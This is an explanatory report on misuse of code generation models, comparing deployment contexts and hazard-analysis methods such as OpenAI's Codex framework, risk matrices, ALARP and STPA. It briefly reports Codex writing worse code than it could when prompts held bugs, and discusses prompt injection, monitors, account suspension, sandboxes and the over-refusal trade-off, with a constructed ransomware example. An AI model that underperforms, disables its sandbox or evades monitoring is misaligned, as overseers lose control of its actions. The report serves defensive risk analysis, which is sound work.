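# Misuse of code generation models: analysing hazards by deployment context, and how well general mitigations work

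## Code generation models, where they run and how they can be misused

A code generation model is a language model that writes, completes or edits software in response to existing code or a request in ordinary language. Developers train these models on large amounts of human-written code, most of it probably from public repositories on sites such as GitHub. Some models specialise in programming. Others are general-purpose models that can also write code, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) counts both kinds as code generation models.

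Early code generation products worked much like word completion on a phone. In mid-2021 OpenAI released Codex, a version of GPT-3 further trained on code from GitHub, and a production version of Codex powered GitHub's Copilot assistant. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that Codex solved 28.8 percent of 164 hand-written programming problems at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. Chat interfaces came next, and then products that run the code they write. These products include coding agents, which are code generation models that run commands, read the results and continue over many steps.

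The same ability can help someone write malware or break into a system. The danger depends a good deal on the deployment context, meaning the product, users, permissions, connected systems and oversight around the model.

### Four deployments

The oldest way to deploy a code generation model is as autocomplete in a code editor. As the user types, the editor sends the surrounding code to the vendor's model, which returns a suggestion for the next few lines. Anyone with a subscription can use it; Copilot had 1.8 million paying subscribers by spring 2024, according to Microsoft figures cited by Ji and colleagues. The model only proposes text, and the user decides whether to accept or edit it, a point Chen and colleagues make when they compare Codex with the auto-complete in a document editor. The vendor receives the code around the cursor and can withhold a suggestion, but it cannot see what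 the user later does with the finished program.

An application programming interface (API) lets other software send requests to a model and get text back. Anyone who opens an account with a public API can build software on it, which gives that customer's own users access to the model too, though the provider may never deal with them. What the output can affect depends on the customer's software, which might display the code or run it on a live server. The provider can still do a lot on its side. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, describe checking each output before the API returns it. They also suggest capping requests per unit of time and collecting statistics on normal use so that an abnormal volume stands out.

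How much the provider can see depends partly on its contract with the customer. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have their content left out of those logs, which is called zero data retention, but they then take on responsibility for their own users' conduct. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks become visible only over several interactions, while the company's existing checks under zero data retention judged each interaction alone. OpenAI's remedy is an automated review across related interactions, which gives the company the type and severity of a suspected problem but not the underlying text.

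A coding agent with a shell and network access can do most of what its user could do at a keyboard. The shell, or command line, lets it start other programs, and the network connection lets it reach other people's machines. One example is OpenAI's current agent, which reuses the name Codex. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent on a user's own computer normally reads files, edits them and runs commands inside one working folder, with the network off. It has to ask before it edits anything outside the folder or goes online. An optional reviewer agent can answer those requests in the user's place, checking for problems such as attempts to copy data out or search for credentials. The user can also select a mode with no approval prompts and no sandbox (the operating system's barrier around the agent), though OpenAI advises against it.

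These controls mainly protect the user from the agent. They do little to protect other people from a malicious user, who can switch them off unless an employer's administrators have imposed settings that take precedence. To stop such a user, the provider has to rely on the model still running on its servers. The agent's proposed commands and the results it reads pass through the provider's systems, so the provider can inspect them and close the user's account.

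Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model (the numbers it learned in training), run the model on their own hardware and connect it to whatever they like. The developer cannot see this use or take back the downloaded copies. Users can also train the model further, which may undo the training that leads it to refuse harmful requests. IISD, a policy institute, reported in its summary of an international expert assessment that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and trace.

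The remaining defences are those the developer applied before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks removing hazardous material from training data among the most durable, since no later user can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. But a model with filtered training data can still use dangerous information that someone supplies through a search tool, and researchers have not yet established which training content produces which capability. The second problem is probably worse for code than for other subjects, because a model that programs well has already learned much of what a simple attack tool requires.

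### Misuse and its neighbours

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines "malicious use" in nearly the same way and distinguishes it from malfunction, in which a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. According to the report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, criminals actively use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and underground marketplaces sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires.

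Insecure code can also lead to break-ins, but here the user wants a working program and the model supplies one with a security flaw. Ji and colleagues gave five models the same set of prompts and found bugs in almost half of the resulting snippets, many of a kind attackers could exploit. Veracode, a company that sells software security services, ran 80 coding tasks on more than 100 models and found security flaws in 45 percent of cases, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). Both teams chose tasks that could be solved insecurely, so neither figure measures how often flaws occur in everyday programming. The remedies are code review and automatic code analysis. Checking the user's identity or intentions would not help, because the user meant no harm.

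Agents that act against their instructions are a separate problem. Chen and colleagues call a system misaligned if it can do what its user wants but does something else. In their example, which is mild, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of when the prompt contained subtle bugs, even when the prompt also asked for correct code. The gap grew with model size. An agent that deletes files its user told it to leave alone would be more serious. Nobody intends the harm in either case, so the safeguards have to constrain the agent, whoever is using it.

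Some cases are hard to classify. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a web page or file, and someone else's agent reads and follows them. This fits the definition of misuse because the outsider deliberately uses a model to cause harm, but the account belongs to the victim, so a check on account holders would find nothing wrong.

### The dual-use problem

Even when harm is deliberate, the request for code often doesn't reveal it. For example, a computer on a network offers its services (web pages, email, remote login) through numbered ports, and a port scanner tries these one after another and lists the ones that respond. An administrator runs it to find a service that somebody forgot to turn off, while an intruder runs it to choose where to attempt a break-in. Both can use the same program and ask a model for it in the same words. The difference is whether the owner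 of the scanned machines has given permission, which can't be determined from the code.

Tools like this are dual-use, meaning useful for both defence and attack, as is much security work. Penetration testers, for instance, attack a client's systems with the client's agreement to find weak points before real attackers do. A developer can therefore err by letting a model comply with risky requests (over-compliance) or by refusing or blocking legitimate ones (over-refusal). *CyberDualEval (2026)*, a benchmark for models with cybersecurity skills, measures both errors. A model that refused every security question would show no over-compliance but would be useless to defenders.

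Deployment context can help a provider judge whether a request is legitimate. If a company gives an agent only to its own security staff and connects it only to machines the company owns, a request for a port scan is routine. If the same request comes from an anonymous account on a public API, the provider has little evidence of whether it is legitimate or malicious.

### Hazard, risk and mitigation

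The terms for comparing such situations come from safety engineering. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military equipment, defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a harmful event. Risk combines the severity of that event with its probability, and a mitigation either eliminates the hazard or lowers the severity or probability. Harm is the resulting death, injury, damage or loss. Suppose a provider lets anonymous customers run a coding agent with network access. The anonymous access is a hazard, and if a customer steals a hospital's records, the harm is what the hospital suffers as a result. Verifying customers' identities would make the theft less probable, and limiting how long an agent can run might make it less severe.

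Khlaaf and colleagues describe hazard analysis as collecting and interpreting information on hazards and the conditions that produce them, to find the significant risks. They rated hazards for Codex on scales adapted from the military standard. The Department of Defense wrote its definitions for *unintentional* harm, so these scales need some caution when applied to misuse. Unlike a worn part, an attacker can adapt, so a probability estimate can go out of date as soon as a new safeguard gives attackers a reason to change their approach.

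Three families of mitigation come up in most deployments.

- A filter checks a request before the model answers it, or an output before the user receives it, and blocks what it classes as harmful. It can be as simple as a word list or as elaborate as a second model.
- Access control limits who may use which capability, and how much of it. It includes rate limits and know-your-customer checks, in which a provider verifies a user's identity, and sometimes purpose, before granting access.
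- A monitor watches a model's use and flags suspected misuse, during a session or afterwards. It can take many steps into account together, but a flag that arrives after the session comes too late to block anything.

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a filter or monitor catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. A monitor might check 10,000 harmless sessions and 20 sessions of misuse. If it flags 18 of the 20 and 100 of the harmless sessions, its recall is 90 percent and its false-positive rate is 1 percent. But only 18 of the 118 sessions that staff must then review, about 15 percent, are misuse. With the same false-positive rate and only 2 sessions of misuse, a monitor that caught both would still flag 100 harmless sessions. Recall therefore means little without the false-positive rate, and even both together can mislead without a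 rough estimate of how common misuse is.

### Context and general mitigations

Chen and colleagues wrote that "a contextual approach is critical to effective hazard analysis and mitigation", and added that a few broad categories of mitigation are important to consider in any deployment. Their tests of Codex, a weak model by later standards, suggested that it did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware. They thought rate limits and abuse monitoring could manage the threat in the near term, but warned that these measures might not keep pace as models improved.

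For misuse, "any deployment" in the second half of the claim should read "any deployment that the developer hosts". The paper itself contains this qualification, since it proposes user review, restrictions on use cases, monitoring and rate limits against malicious use for a model that a company offers as a service, for example through an API. Autocomplete and hosted agents meet that condition, but with downloadable weights there is no service to monitor or limit.

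It is still unclear how well the general measures work in hosted deployments. Khlaaf and colleagues expected several of them to be broadly relevant but declined to rank them, because the right choice depends on local costs and the model's capabilities. They also left open how much each measure would reduce a given risk.

Several kinds of evidence bear on that question. Paper analysis, including hazard analysis, works from a description of the system. It can identify a hazard before it harms anyone and match it with a mitigation, but its probabilities are judgments. Experiments can measure uplift, which is how much closer to causing harm a person gets with the model than without it, and they can measure a filter's recall. Strictly speaking, their results hold only for the models, tasks and test subjects involved. Surveys can establish which mitigations developers have adopted, or say they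 have adopted, but a widely used mitigation may still work badly. Only observation of live systems involves real attackers pursuing their own ends, but it misses any misuse that nobody notices, and the developer of a downloaded model has no logs to search.

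## OpenAI's hazard analysis for Codex, step by step

Khlaaf and colleagues published their hazard analysis of Codex in July 2022, about a year after OpenAI released the model. Their main case was the Codex API, which let customers send the model any prompt they liked. The method has five steps: test what the model can do, search for hazards, rate each hazard for severity and probability, choose mitigations, and rate each hazard again.

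### Capability before risk

Khlaaf and colleagues tested Codex's capabilities before analysing its hazards, an order they admit may look counter-intuitive. Engineers who analyse a braking system can start with the hazards because they already know roughly what the system does and how it fails, but nobody knew this about large language models. To judge how likely someone is to build a weapons system with Codex, for example, an analyst has to know whether Codex can write that kind of software.

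Existing measures, such as cyclomatic complexity, didn't help much. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a program, which gives some idea of how many bugs to expect but not of how capable the programmer was. Khlaaf and colleagues graded the task instead of the program. They applied attributes used to describe formal specifications (exact mathematical statements of what a program must do) to prompts in ordinary language. A prompt could be harder because it was more abstract, leaving the model to work out the design, or because it required more complicated reasoning about the program's state.

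Codex generally managed the easier tasks and failed the harder ones:

- With two or three variables that depended on one another, the results were encouraging. With four or more, Codex struggled to work out how they related to the intended output, even when the prompt was fairly short.
- Temporal reasoning means keeping track of a program's earlier and later states. Codex did relatively well with short rules, such as never dividing by zero or leaving a loop under a given condition, but it failed on complex and unusual ones.
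- Concurrent programs do several things at once, and the parts must not interfere with one another. Codex produced no correct solution to any task that required this kind of coordination.
- Codex worked best on a specification that fitted into one function or module. System-level specifications, such as the requirements for an aircraft, were beyond it.

These findings are an expert's descriptions rather than scores. Codex's answers also depended so heavily on wording that a single word could decide whether the code was correct, and the evaluators were therefore reluctant to say with certainty which attributes it had mastered. The tests also covered general programming, not skill at attacking systems.

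### Hazards, losses and severity

The search for hazards covers six sources:

- applications of the model, from health and employment to safety-critical systems
- alignment with the user's intentions
- system design and implementation, including the interface and the documentation
- regulatory and legal oversight, such as export control and intellectual property
- defence and security
- economic and environmental impacts

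Khlaaf and colleagues recommend a team with backgrounds in safety, policy, security, engineering and law, so that the search for hazards is broad. Programmers working alone might find mostly programming faults.

Next, the analysts need to say what counts as harm. Khlaaf and colleagues define four losses, each of which the API's output must cause or help to cause:

- L1, direct harm, covers physical or psychological injury, damage to property or the environment, denial of important services, violations of human rights, and the erosion of social and democratic structures.
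- L2 covers incitement, manipulation and radicalisation, where the output is a significant cause of someone's harming themselves or others, or joining an extremist group.
- L3, discriminatory harm, means contributing to systemic harm against any group, for example through hidden bias in a tool that evaluates loan applicants.
- L4, consequential error, means leading people or institutions into mistakes that damage someone's quality of life. Misinformation counts only if it leads to harm.

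A cyberattack would usually fall under L1, as damage to property or denial of a service. The losses then feed into four severity categories.

| Category | Harm |
|---|---|
| 1, catastrophic | A death, permanent total disability, direct harm, loss of a system, or serious environmental damage that is irreversible |
| 2, critical | Permanent partial disability; injury, manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that could put several people in hospital; consequential error for many people; serious but reversible environmental damage |
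| 3, major | Injury or consequential error for a few people, or moderate and reversible environmental damage |
| 4, minor | Injury or consequential error with no long-term harm, or minimal environmental damage |

OpenAI adapted these categories from the military standard because its definitions did not cover harms such as manipulation or discrimination, but left out the standard's financial thresholds. The Department of Defense rates a loss of $10 million or more as catastrophic even if nobody is hurt, and uses thresholds of $1 million and $100,000 to separate the lower categories. The omission matters for cybercrime, where the main loss is often financial.

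Another problem with Category 1 is that it includes "direct harm" with no minimum severity. One of the authors' examples is abusive text that makes someone suffer. Under a literal reading, a sufficiently hurtful insult would be catastrophic. The authors presumably relied on judgment to avoid that result.

### Probability and the decision table

The probability levels come from the same military standard, MIL-STD-882E. For a single item of equipment, a "frequent" event (A) is likely to happen often during the item's life. A "probable" one (B) will happen several times, and an "occasional" one (C) is likely to happen at some point. "Remote" (D) means unlikely but possible, and "improbable" (E) means so unlikely that one can assume it won't happen. Khlaaf and colleagues leave out the standard's sixth level, F, which covers eliminated hazards. They often had no failure rates, so they used their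 capability tests to help choose among the verbal levels. The standard permits this where data are lacking.

The hazard risk index combines a severity number with a probability letter. For example, a critical hazard that will probably occur is a 2B. The index determines what management has to do.

| Hazard risk index | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A | Unacceptable: stop operations and fix the problem immediately |
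| 1D, 2C, 2D, 3B, 3C | Undesirable: upper management decides whether to accept the risk |
| 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B | Acceptable once management has reviewed the risk |
| 4C, 4D, 4E | Acceptable, with no review needed |

These groupings are identical to those in an example from the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), an earlier edition of the standard. The department warned that its examples would not suit every programme. The 2012 edition has a different matrix, with risk levels from high to low. If we match its four levels to the four decisions above, three cells (3A, 2D and 3C) are one level less serious than in 1993. An analyst's choice of edition can therefore change the decision for the same product.

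### Two rows from the paper

Khlaaf and colleagues print three sample rows from their analysis. Each row lists the hazard's source, description, triggering events and effects, followed by the initial index, the controls, the index after those controls, and a way to verify that the controls work.

One row concerns help with weapons or aerospace systems. The trigger is a user describing the purpose of such a system, after which Codex writes some of its functions. This could make it easier for malicious states or political groups to build lethal systems. The initial index is 1E, with severity 1 because the effects include deaths and probability E because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. The controls are a rate limit and a restriction on generating nested or helper functions, the small subprograms on which larger ones rely. They change the index to 3E, which, like 1E,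 is acceptable with management review.

It is odd that a rate limit should change the severity rating, because capping a user's requests makes a large project slower and perhaps less likely to succeed, which sounds like a reduction in probability. But the probability was already E, the lowest level used in the analysis, and the Department of Defense reserves F for hazards that no longer exist, so any improvement could only appear as lower severity.

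The paper does not explain the change, though there is a case for it. Some kinds of misuse do more harm with every request, and a rate limit makes these less severe. For example, a fraudster who needs a fresh program for each victim will reach fewer victims. But a group that takes three months to finish a weapon instead of one still ends up with the same weapon. Codex's share of the harm would be smaller if it contributed only minor parts under these controls, but the effect listed in the row is death or harm to civilians and soldiers, not Codex's share of it.

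The question becomes important as models improve. The probability rating of E depended on Codex's inability to write large programs, which current coding agents can write. If the probability rises only one level, to D, the hazard without controls is a 1D, which is undesirable. If rate limits reduce severity to 3, the controlled hazard is a 3D and remains acceptable with review. If they don't, it remains a 1D, and upper management has to decide whether to accept it.

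Another row concerns buggy code, which is a problem of faulty output rather than misuse. A programmer using Copilot enters code that contains a bug, and Copilot continues it with further defects. The finished software exposes its users to security and privacy breaches. The initial index is 2B, rated unacceptable. The controls are code analysis and security tools, training aimed at blocking malicious suggestions, and documentation of the model's limits. They reduce the index to 2C, rated undesirable.

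The change in probability makes sense here because analysis tools can catch some of the defects, while a defect that gets past them does as much damage as before. Under the decision table, though, moving from B to C changes the response from stopping operations to letting upper management accept the risk.

The remaining row, on code that encodes bias against particular groups, also goes from 2B to 2C. The analysis of that hazard covers how the harm is distributed as well as its severity and probability.

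### A constructed example: encrypting a directory

None of the three rows deals with ordinary cybercrime. The example that follows is constructed, and its ratings are illustrative judgments, not findings.

Suppose a user asks for a program that encrypts every file in a directory. An accountant might want this before posting a drive to a client. An extortionist might want it as ransomware, to lock a victim's files and demand payment for the key. The hazard is that the model supplies the program to the extortionist. The program is short, uses standard libraries and looks much the same in both cases.

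To rate this hazard, we need two rules that the published framework does not supply, one for severity and one for probability. For severity, we count only the harm that the model's help adds, because otherwise every deployment would get a 1 for the worst imaginable ransomware attack. We also use the military standard's money thresholds. For probability, we consider all of the product's users over one year and use the standard's definitions for a whole fleet. Under those definitions, C means the harm will occur several times, and D means it is unlikely but can reasonably be expected to occur.

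The rating for autocomplete is 3D. The model offers a few lines that the user could have found in a library's documentation, and the user has to do everything else by hand. Someone who can break into a company's network can almost certainly write this program already, so the probability is remote. The added harm might be a small business or a few individuals losing their files, which is major but not critical.

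A public API is rated 2D. The model's output is the same, but the severity is higher because a customer could build a service on the API that supplies tailored programs to many extortionists, which would mean more victims. The probability stays at D because the buyers still have to break in by their own means. A 2D is undesirable in the paper's table, but it is one of the three cells that have a more lenient rating in the 2012 matrix.

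A coding agent with a shell and network access gets a risk rating of 1C, which counts as unacceptable. The agent can run the program, read the errors, correct them and move on to any other machine the user can reach, so it helps with the parts of the attack that take more skill than encryption. The severity is 1 because patients could die if a hospital lost its records, and the cost could exceed $10 million. The probability is C because the agent makes the attack possible for people who could not have managed it alone.

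If the provider runs the same agent in a sealed workspace, with no network connection and only the files the user has uploaded, the agent can lock only the user's own copies. The user can still take the finished program away, but that hazard is roughly the same as in the autocomplete case, which is rated 3D. The sealed workspace greatly lowers the rating, and the provider doesn't have to judge whether the request was honest.

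Another analyst could accept every fact here and still reasonably disagree with all of these ratings. The 1993 edition defines hazard severity by the worst credible accident, and ransomware could credibly cause deaths. Under that definition, the rating for autocomplete becomes 1D (undesirable).

### Choosing mitigations

Khlaaf and colleagues divide mitigations by how soon a developer can apply them. The immediate measures are technically feasible already:

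- documentation of the model's limits and acceptable uses, with a channel for reporting violations
- rate limits, usage statistics and a cap on outputs per request
- output filters, including lists that a customer organisation can set for itself, and monitoring of how customers use the product so that the developer can adapt the filters
- automatic analysis of generated code, to hold back insecure or unsound suggestions
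- detection of prompts that try to turn a code model into a general chatbot
- interface features that highlight generated code or slow the user down enough to review it
- oversight of how the developer collects, stores and uses training data

The long-term measures involve open research problems or heavy investment over the life of the product:

- models whose output follows the grammar of programming languages, so that security tools can analyse it more easily
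- further training on small, curated datasets to reduce bias
- removal from the training data of code libraries that would speed up disinformation, surveillance or the exploitation of security flaws, with classifiers to catch attempts to get around the removal
- classifiers that recognise malicious requests, so that the system can withhold an answer
- models that ask users to clarify vague specifications
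- a programme for the responsible disclosure of security flaws, rewards for people who report bias, and research into economic effects and into paying users for their data

The classification reflects how feasible each mitigation is, not how serious the risk is. In 2022 the most direct defence against misuse, a classifier for malicious requests, was on the long-term list. OpenAI's hazard analysis suggests that rate limits may be the main tool until a model's developer is confident that it has dealt with the hazards, even though they also restrict honest developers.

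Khlaaf and colleagues recommend choosing among these measures using the ALARP principle, under which the remaining risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The principle comes from British workplace safety law. According to *ALARP*, a page by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), judging what is "reasonably practicable" means weighing the risk against the effort, time and cost of controlling it.

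ALARP is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. In a judgment that HSE quotes, the court weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, and excuses the company only if the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* applies the same test to individual measures. Suppose identity checks would cost a provider $200,000 a year and prevent $150,000 of expected harm. An ordinary comparison would reject the checks, but ALARP would probably require them, because the cost is not grossly higher than the benefit. Khlaaf and colleagues describe the principle more loosely, as a balance between realised safety benefits and actual costs.

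The Department of Defense ranks kinds of mitigation. The best option is to design the hazard out of the system, followed by design changes that reduce the risk, protective features, warning devices, and finally signs, procedures and training. The department advises against relying on signs, procedures and training alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. By that ranking, removing exploit code from the training data would come first, then an output filter, then a monitor that alerts staff, and finally documentation.

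### How much weight the ratings can bear

Any version of ALARP requires an estimate of how much a mitigation reduces the risk. Khlaaf and colleagues don't have one, and they leave the question open until developers have evaluated the mitigations over time. The improved ratings in their sample rows therefore reflect what they expect the mitigations to achieve.

A letter gives only a rough idea of how likely a harm is, as the numerical ranges in the 1993 standard show. The Department of Defense gave these ranges only as an example. "Probable" (B) means between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and "occasional" (C) means between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, so a fall from 1.1 percent to 0.9 percent turns a B into a C. "Remote" (D) runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, so a mitigation could make a harm a hundred times rarer, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200,000, without changing the letter. According to slides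 from a 2005 conference of the NDIA, an American defence-industry association, the numbers came from a committee, and one in a million originated in the munitions world and seemed "unapproachable".

A probability also needs a unit, such as per request or per day, and the sample rows don't include one. Even an event with a one-in-a-million chance per request would happen about ten times a day on a service that answers 10 million requests a day.

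Expert judgment has to fill these gaps. Khlaaf acknowledges in a later summary that the method requires a human expert to interpret and classify the model's outputs, and Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge the same about the capability tests in the original paper. Such judgments have a discouraging record in safety engineering more broadly. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), Nancy Leveson argues that severity is fairly manageable to assess, but that nobody can predict likelihood accurately because new systems differ from old ones and people change how they use them. She knew of no scientific evaluation of the risk matrix's accuracy.

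Leveson's evidence comes mostly from a few projects she and her colleagues worked on, so it is anecdotal, as she says herself. The official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated several losses of information as improbable or relatively unlikely. Leveson's team examined the helicopter with STPA, a method for finding unsafe control actions and the circumstances behind them, and found that every failure dismissed as improbable could realistically happen. Many of the scenarios involved flawed software requirements or a confused crew rather than a broken part. In another case, a naval vessel went into service on the strength of its official assessment and collided with a nuclear submarine within two months. STPA had apparently identified a similar scenario, which the people responsible had ignored.

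Several of the faults that Leveson lists are worse for misuse:

- Matrices usually rate failures one at a time and miss combinations of them. An attacker can deliberately combine requests that would each get a low rating.
- People tend to call an event unlikely if they cannot easily think of a way for it to happen. Attackers look for ways that the analyst did not think of.
- Catastrophic events with a low estimated frequency get less attention than they deserve. A 1E for weapons is exactly this kind of rating.
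- Where frequent events are mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than chance would. Cybercrime may well follow that pattern, with many small frauds and few disasters.

Leveson would replace likelihood with the strength of the available controls. The strongest eliminate a cause through design, and the weakest consist only of training and procedures. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, a 2021 thesis, develops a similar alternative to the military matrix. For misuse, a developer would have to estimate how well a filter or an identity check works instead of how many criminals will try to use the model. Both are uncertain, but the developer can at least test a filter before release.

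The Department of Defense also doubts that severity and probability are enough to rate software, so it adds a scale for how much control the software has, from informing an operator to acting where nobody can intervene. An agent that asks permission before each command would do better on this scale than one that doesn't, which is reasonable when the concern is accidents. But in misuse, the person giving permission is the attacker, so approval prompts should not improve the rating.

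Khlaaf and colleagues probably knew of many of these objections, since they cite a 2019 paper by Leveson on improving the risk matrix. They still used one because they wanted a preliminary index for comparing hazards and deciding which were worth controlling, and a rough ranking can do that even where the probability estimates are poor. They also hoped that the expanded severity categories would encourage machine-learning developers to adopt hazard analysis, and would help industries that already use it to account for the harms particular to language models. Finally, they expected their mitigations to reduce even the highest risks if developers kept checking the controls and the model's capabilities, although nobody could yet quantify the reduction.

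The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* similarly advises against using a matrix as the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues, but accepts using one to pick out high-consequence issues for closer study. A matrix used this way would pick out the weapons hazard because of its severity, however improbable it seemed.

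## Other methods for analysing a deployment

A risk matrix can identify a hazard for closer study, but studying it requires another method, and analysts have at least six to choose from. Some start from the product, some from the attacker and one from the model alone, so not all of their results change when a provider changes the deployment. For example, a company might give a coding agent only to its own security staff, for use on its own machines, and later start selling the same agent to the public. Misuse would become much more likely even though the model was the same, so a method for analysing deployments should give a different result.

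### Operating conditions

Khlaaf (2023), the lead author of the Codex framework, criticised it in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. Khlaaf argued that the framework's list of hazard sources was too general to support a systematic search, and that the framework didn't explain how to carry out an assessment across many applications.

Khlaaf proposes borrowing a concept from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. Khlaaf argues that the risks of a general-purpose model are intractable because nobody can assess every conceivable use, so the developer should assess each intended use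 separately.

The assessor begins by choosing one application and a level of detail, such as the whole product or a single component. Five categories then describe the operating conditions:

- the application or domain, such as health or finance
- the users and other people involved, including anyone who supervises or corrects the system
- the vector, meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as training data or an interface
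- protected characteristics, such as race or disability
- assets, such as data, computing power and money

The assessor works through combinations of these and records each hazard with its trigger and effects. As in the Codex analysis, the team rates each hazard before and after mitigation, but here it repeats the process until no undesirable risk remains. The output is a table of hazards for one use.

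This makes the job finite and can produce limits that a provider can enforce. For example, if the operating conditions include only the company's own machines, a network rule can block connections to all others.

Operating conditions are hard to apply to misuse because they describe what the designer intended. A self-driving car can detect snow and stop, but if an attacker describes a victim's network as their own, the provider may have no way to tell that the agent has left its intended conditions. Khlaaf's list of people includes end users, data owners and data labellers, but no attackers, so an assessor concerned with misuse would have to add them (Khlaaf encourages additions). Khlaaf also leaves estimating likelihood to future work, so Leveson's objections to the risk matrix still apply.

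### System-theoretic process analysis

STPA, the method that Leveson's team used on the Black Hawk helicopter, does without likelihood. It treats safety as a problem of control, since a system can cause a loss even when every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides the analysis into four steps:

1. Stakeholders list the losses they want to prevent. Analysts then identify the hazards that would lead to these losses in the worst conditions, and turn each hazard into a constraint that the system must satisfy.
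2. The analysts draw a control structure, a diagram of who controls what, with which commands and on the basis of what feedback.
3. They take each command and look for contexts in which it would be unsafe. A controller might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or end it too soon or too late.
4. They work out how each unsafe command could come about, for example through missing feedback, and how a correct command might fail to take effect.

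The method produces requirements and test cases. Leveson and Thomas apply the same steps to cybersecurity, and Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) agree in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that the method suits security as well as safety.

Suppose a provider runs a coding agent with network access and can suspend users' accounts. Two possible losses are that an outsider loses data, money or a service, and that a legitimate user loses a tool they urgently need. The main hazard is that the agent runs commands on a machine without its owner's permission. The constraint is that the agent must not do this and, if it does, the provider must stop it before the owner suffers a loss. The controller is the provider's abuse team, which gets feedback from a monitor's flags, usage logs and victims' complaints. The team's command to suspend an account can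 be unsafe in all four ways.

| Unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The team leaves an account open while its agent breaks into a hospital's network |
| Given when harmful | The team suspends the hospital's own security staff while they are using the agent to shut out an intruder |
| Given too late | The team suspends the intruder's account after the agent has copied the patient records |
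| Ended too soon | The team restores a stolen account on appeal while the thief still has the password |

A suspension may come late for several reasons. The monitor may review sessions only after they finish, or flags may wait in a long queue for a person to confirm them. The team may also have acted in time, but suspension blocks only new sessions and lets the running one continue. In that case the provider needs to make suspension end running sessions too, and no test of the model would have revealed the problem.

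Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, found similar problems when they applied STPA and two related methods to coding agents inside a generic AI company. They studied loss of control over the agent, but some of their findings also apply to misuse. For example, they questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay was adequate given how fast agents act. They also found that the published policies named a role with authority to expand a deployment but none with matching authority to contract it. They warn that other analysts could plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. The method still depends on the analysts' judgment, though it lets others inspect that judgment.

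Some STPA requirements can become rules that software enforces. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this on paper for an agent that reschedules meetings. They started with what each stakeholder values, restated each value as a loss (privacy became a leak of private information), and derived rules about which data may go into which tool. Software outside the agent would block some actions, require others, allow some freely and ask the user to confirm the rest. They then used a formal checker to search every sequence of steps up to a set length. The checker quickly found leaks without the rules and found none with them.

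Doshi and colleagues chose a narrow agent because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one. This difficulty seriously limits the method for coding agents, which have to run many kinds of commands. A malicious user would confirm every request, but a rule that blocks an action can still work against them if they can't change it.

### Attack chains

An attacker usually has to get through several stages, and easily available help matters most at the stages that take the most resources. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a method around this idea in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). The method uses a standard division of an attack into seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the malicious program), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives (such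 as stealing data).

Analysts first choose a set of representative attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and on records of other incidents, to choose seven types, including phishing and malware. Next, analysts look for bottlenecks, the phases that cost an attacker most, and test the model on tasks that resemble them. Finally, they combine the results into a cost differential score, which estimates how much the model could reduce the cost of attacks.

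To check the bottlenecks, ten offensive security experts at Google estimated how many working days a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat thirteen major attacks, such as WannaCry and SolarWinds, without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars, using a salary of $500,000, and counted any phase that made up at least 10 percent of an attack's total cost as a bottleneck. Weaponisation was a bottleneck in nine attacks and reconnaissance in seven, with average shares of about 36 and 19 percent.

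An analyst can use these shares to judge how much a test result matters. If a model halves the cost of a phase that takes 36 percent of the budget, the attack becomes 18 percent cheaper, but halving the cost of a 3 percent phase saves only 1.5 percent. Defenders can also use the shares to see which phases to make more expensive.

The estimates are rough, though. Only one or two experts initially assessed each attack, and some of the averages are hard to interpret. For example, exploitation supposedly passed 10 percent in four attacks, but its average share across those four is 9.8 percent. A more basic problem is that the costs assume a skilled professional. Some phases are impossible for a novice, and cost savings don't capture the effect of a model that makes them possible.

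The cost differential score describes the model, but Rodriguez and colleagues also propose measuring the extra resources a safeguard forces attackers who use AI to spend. For instance, if suspensions force an attacker to spend two days a month setting up new accounts, the estimate should include those two days.

### Quantitative models

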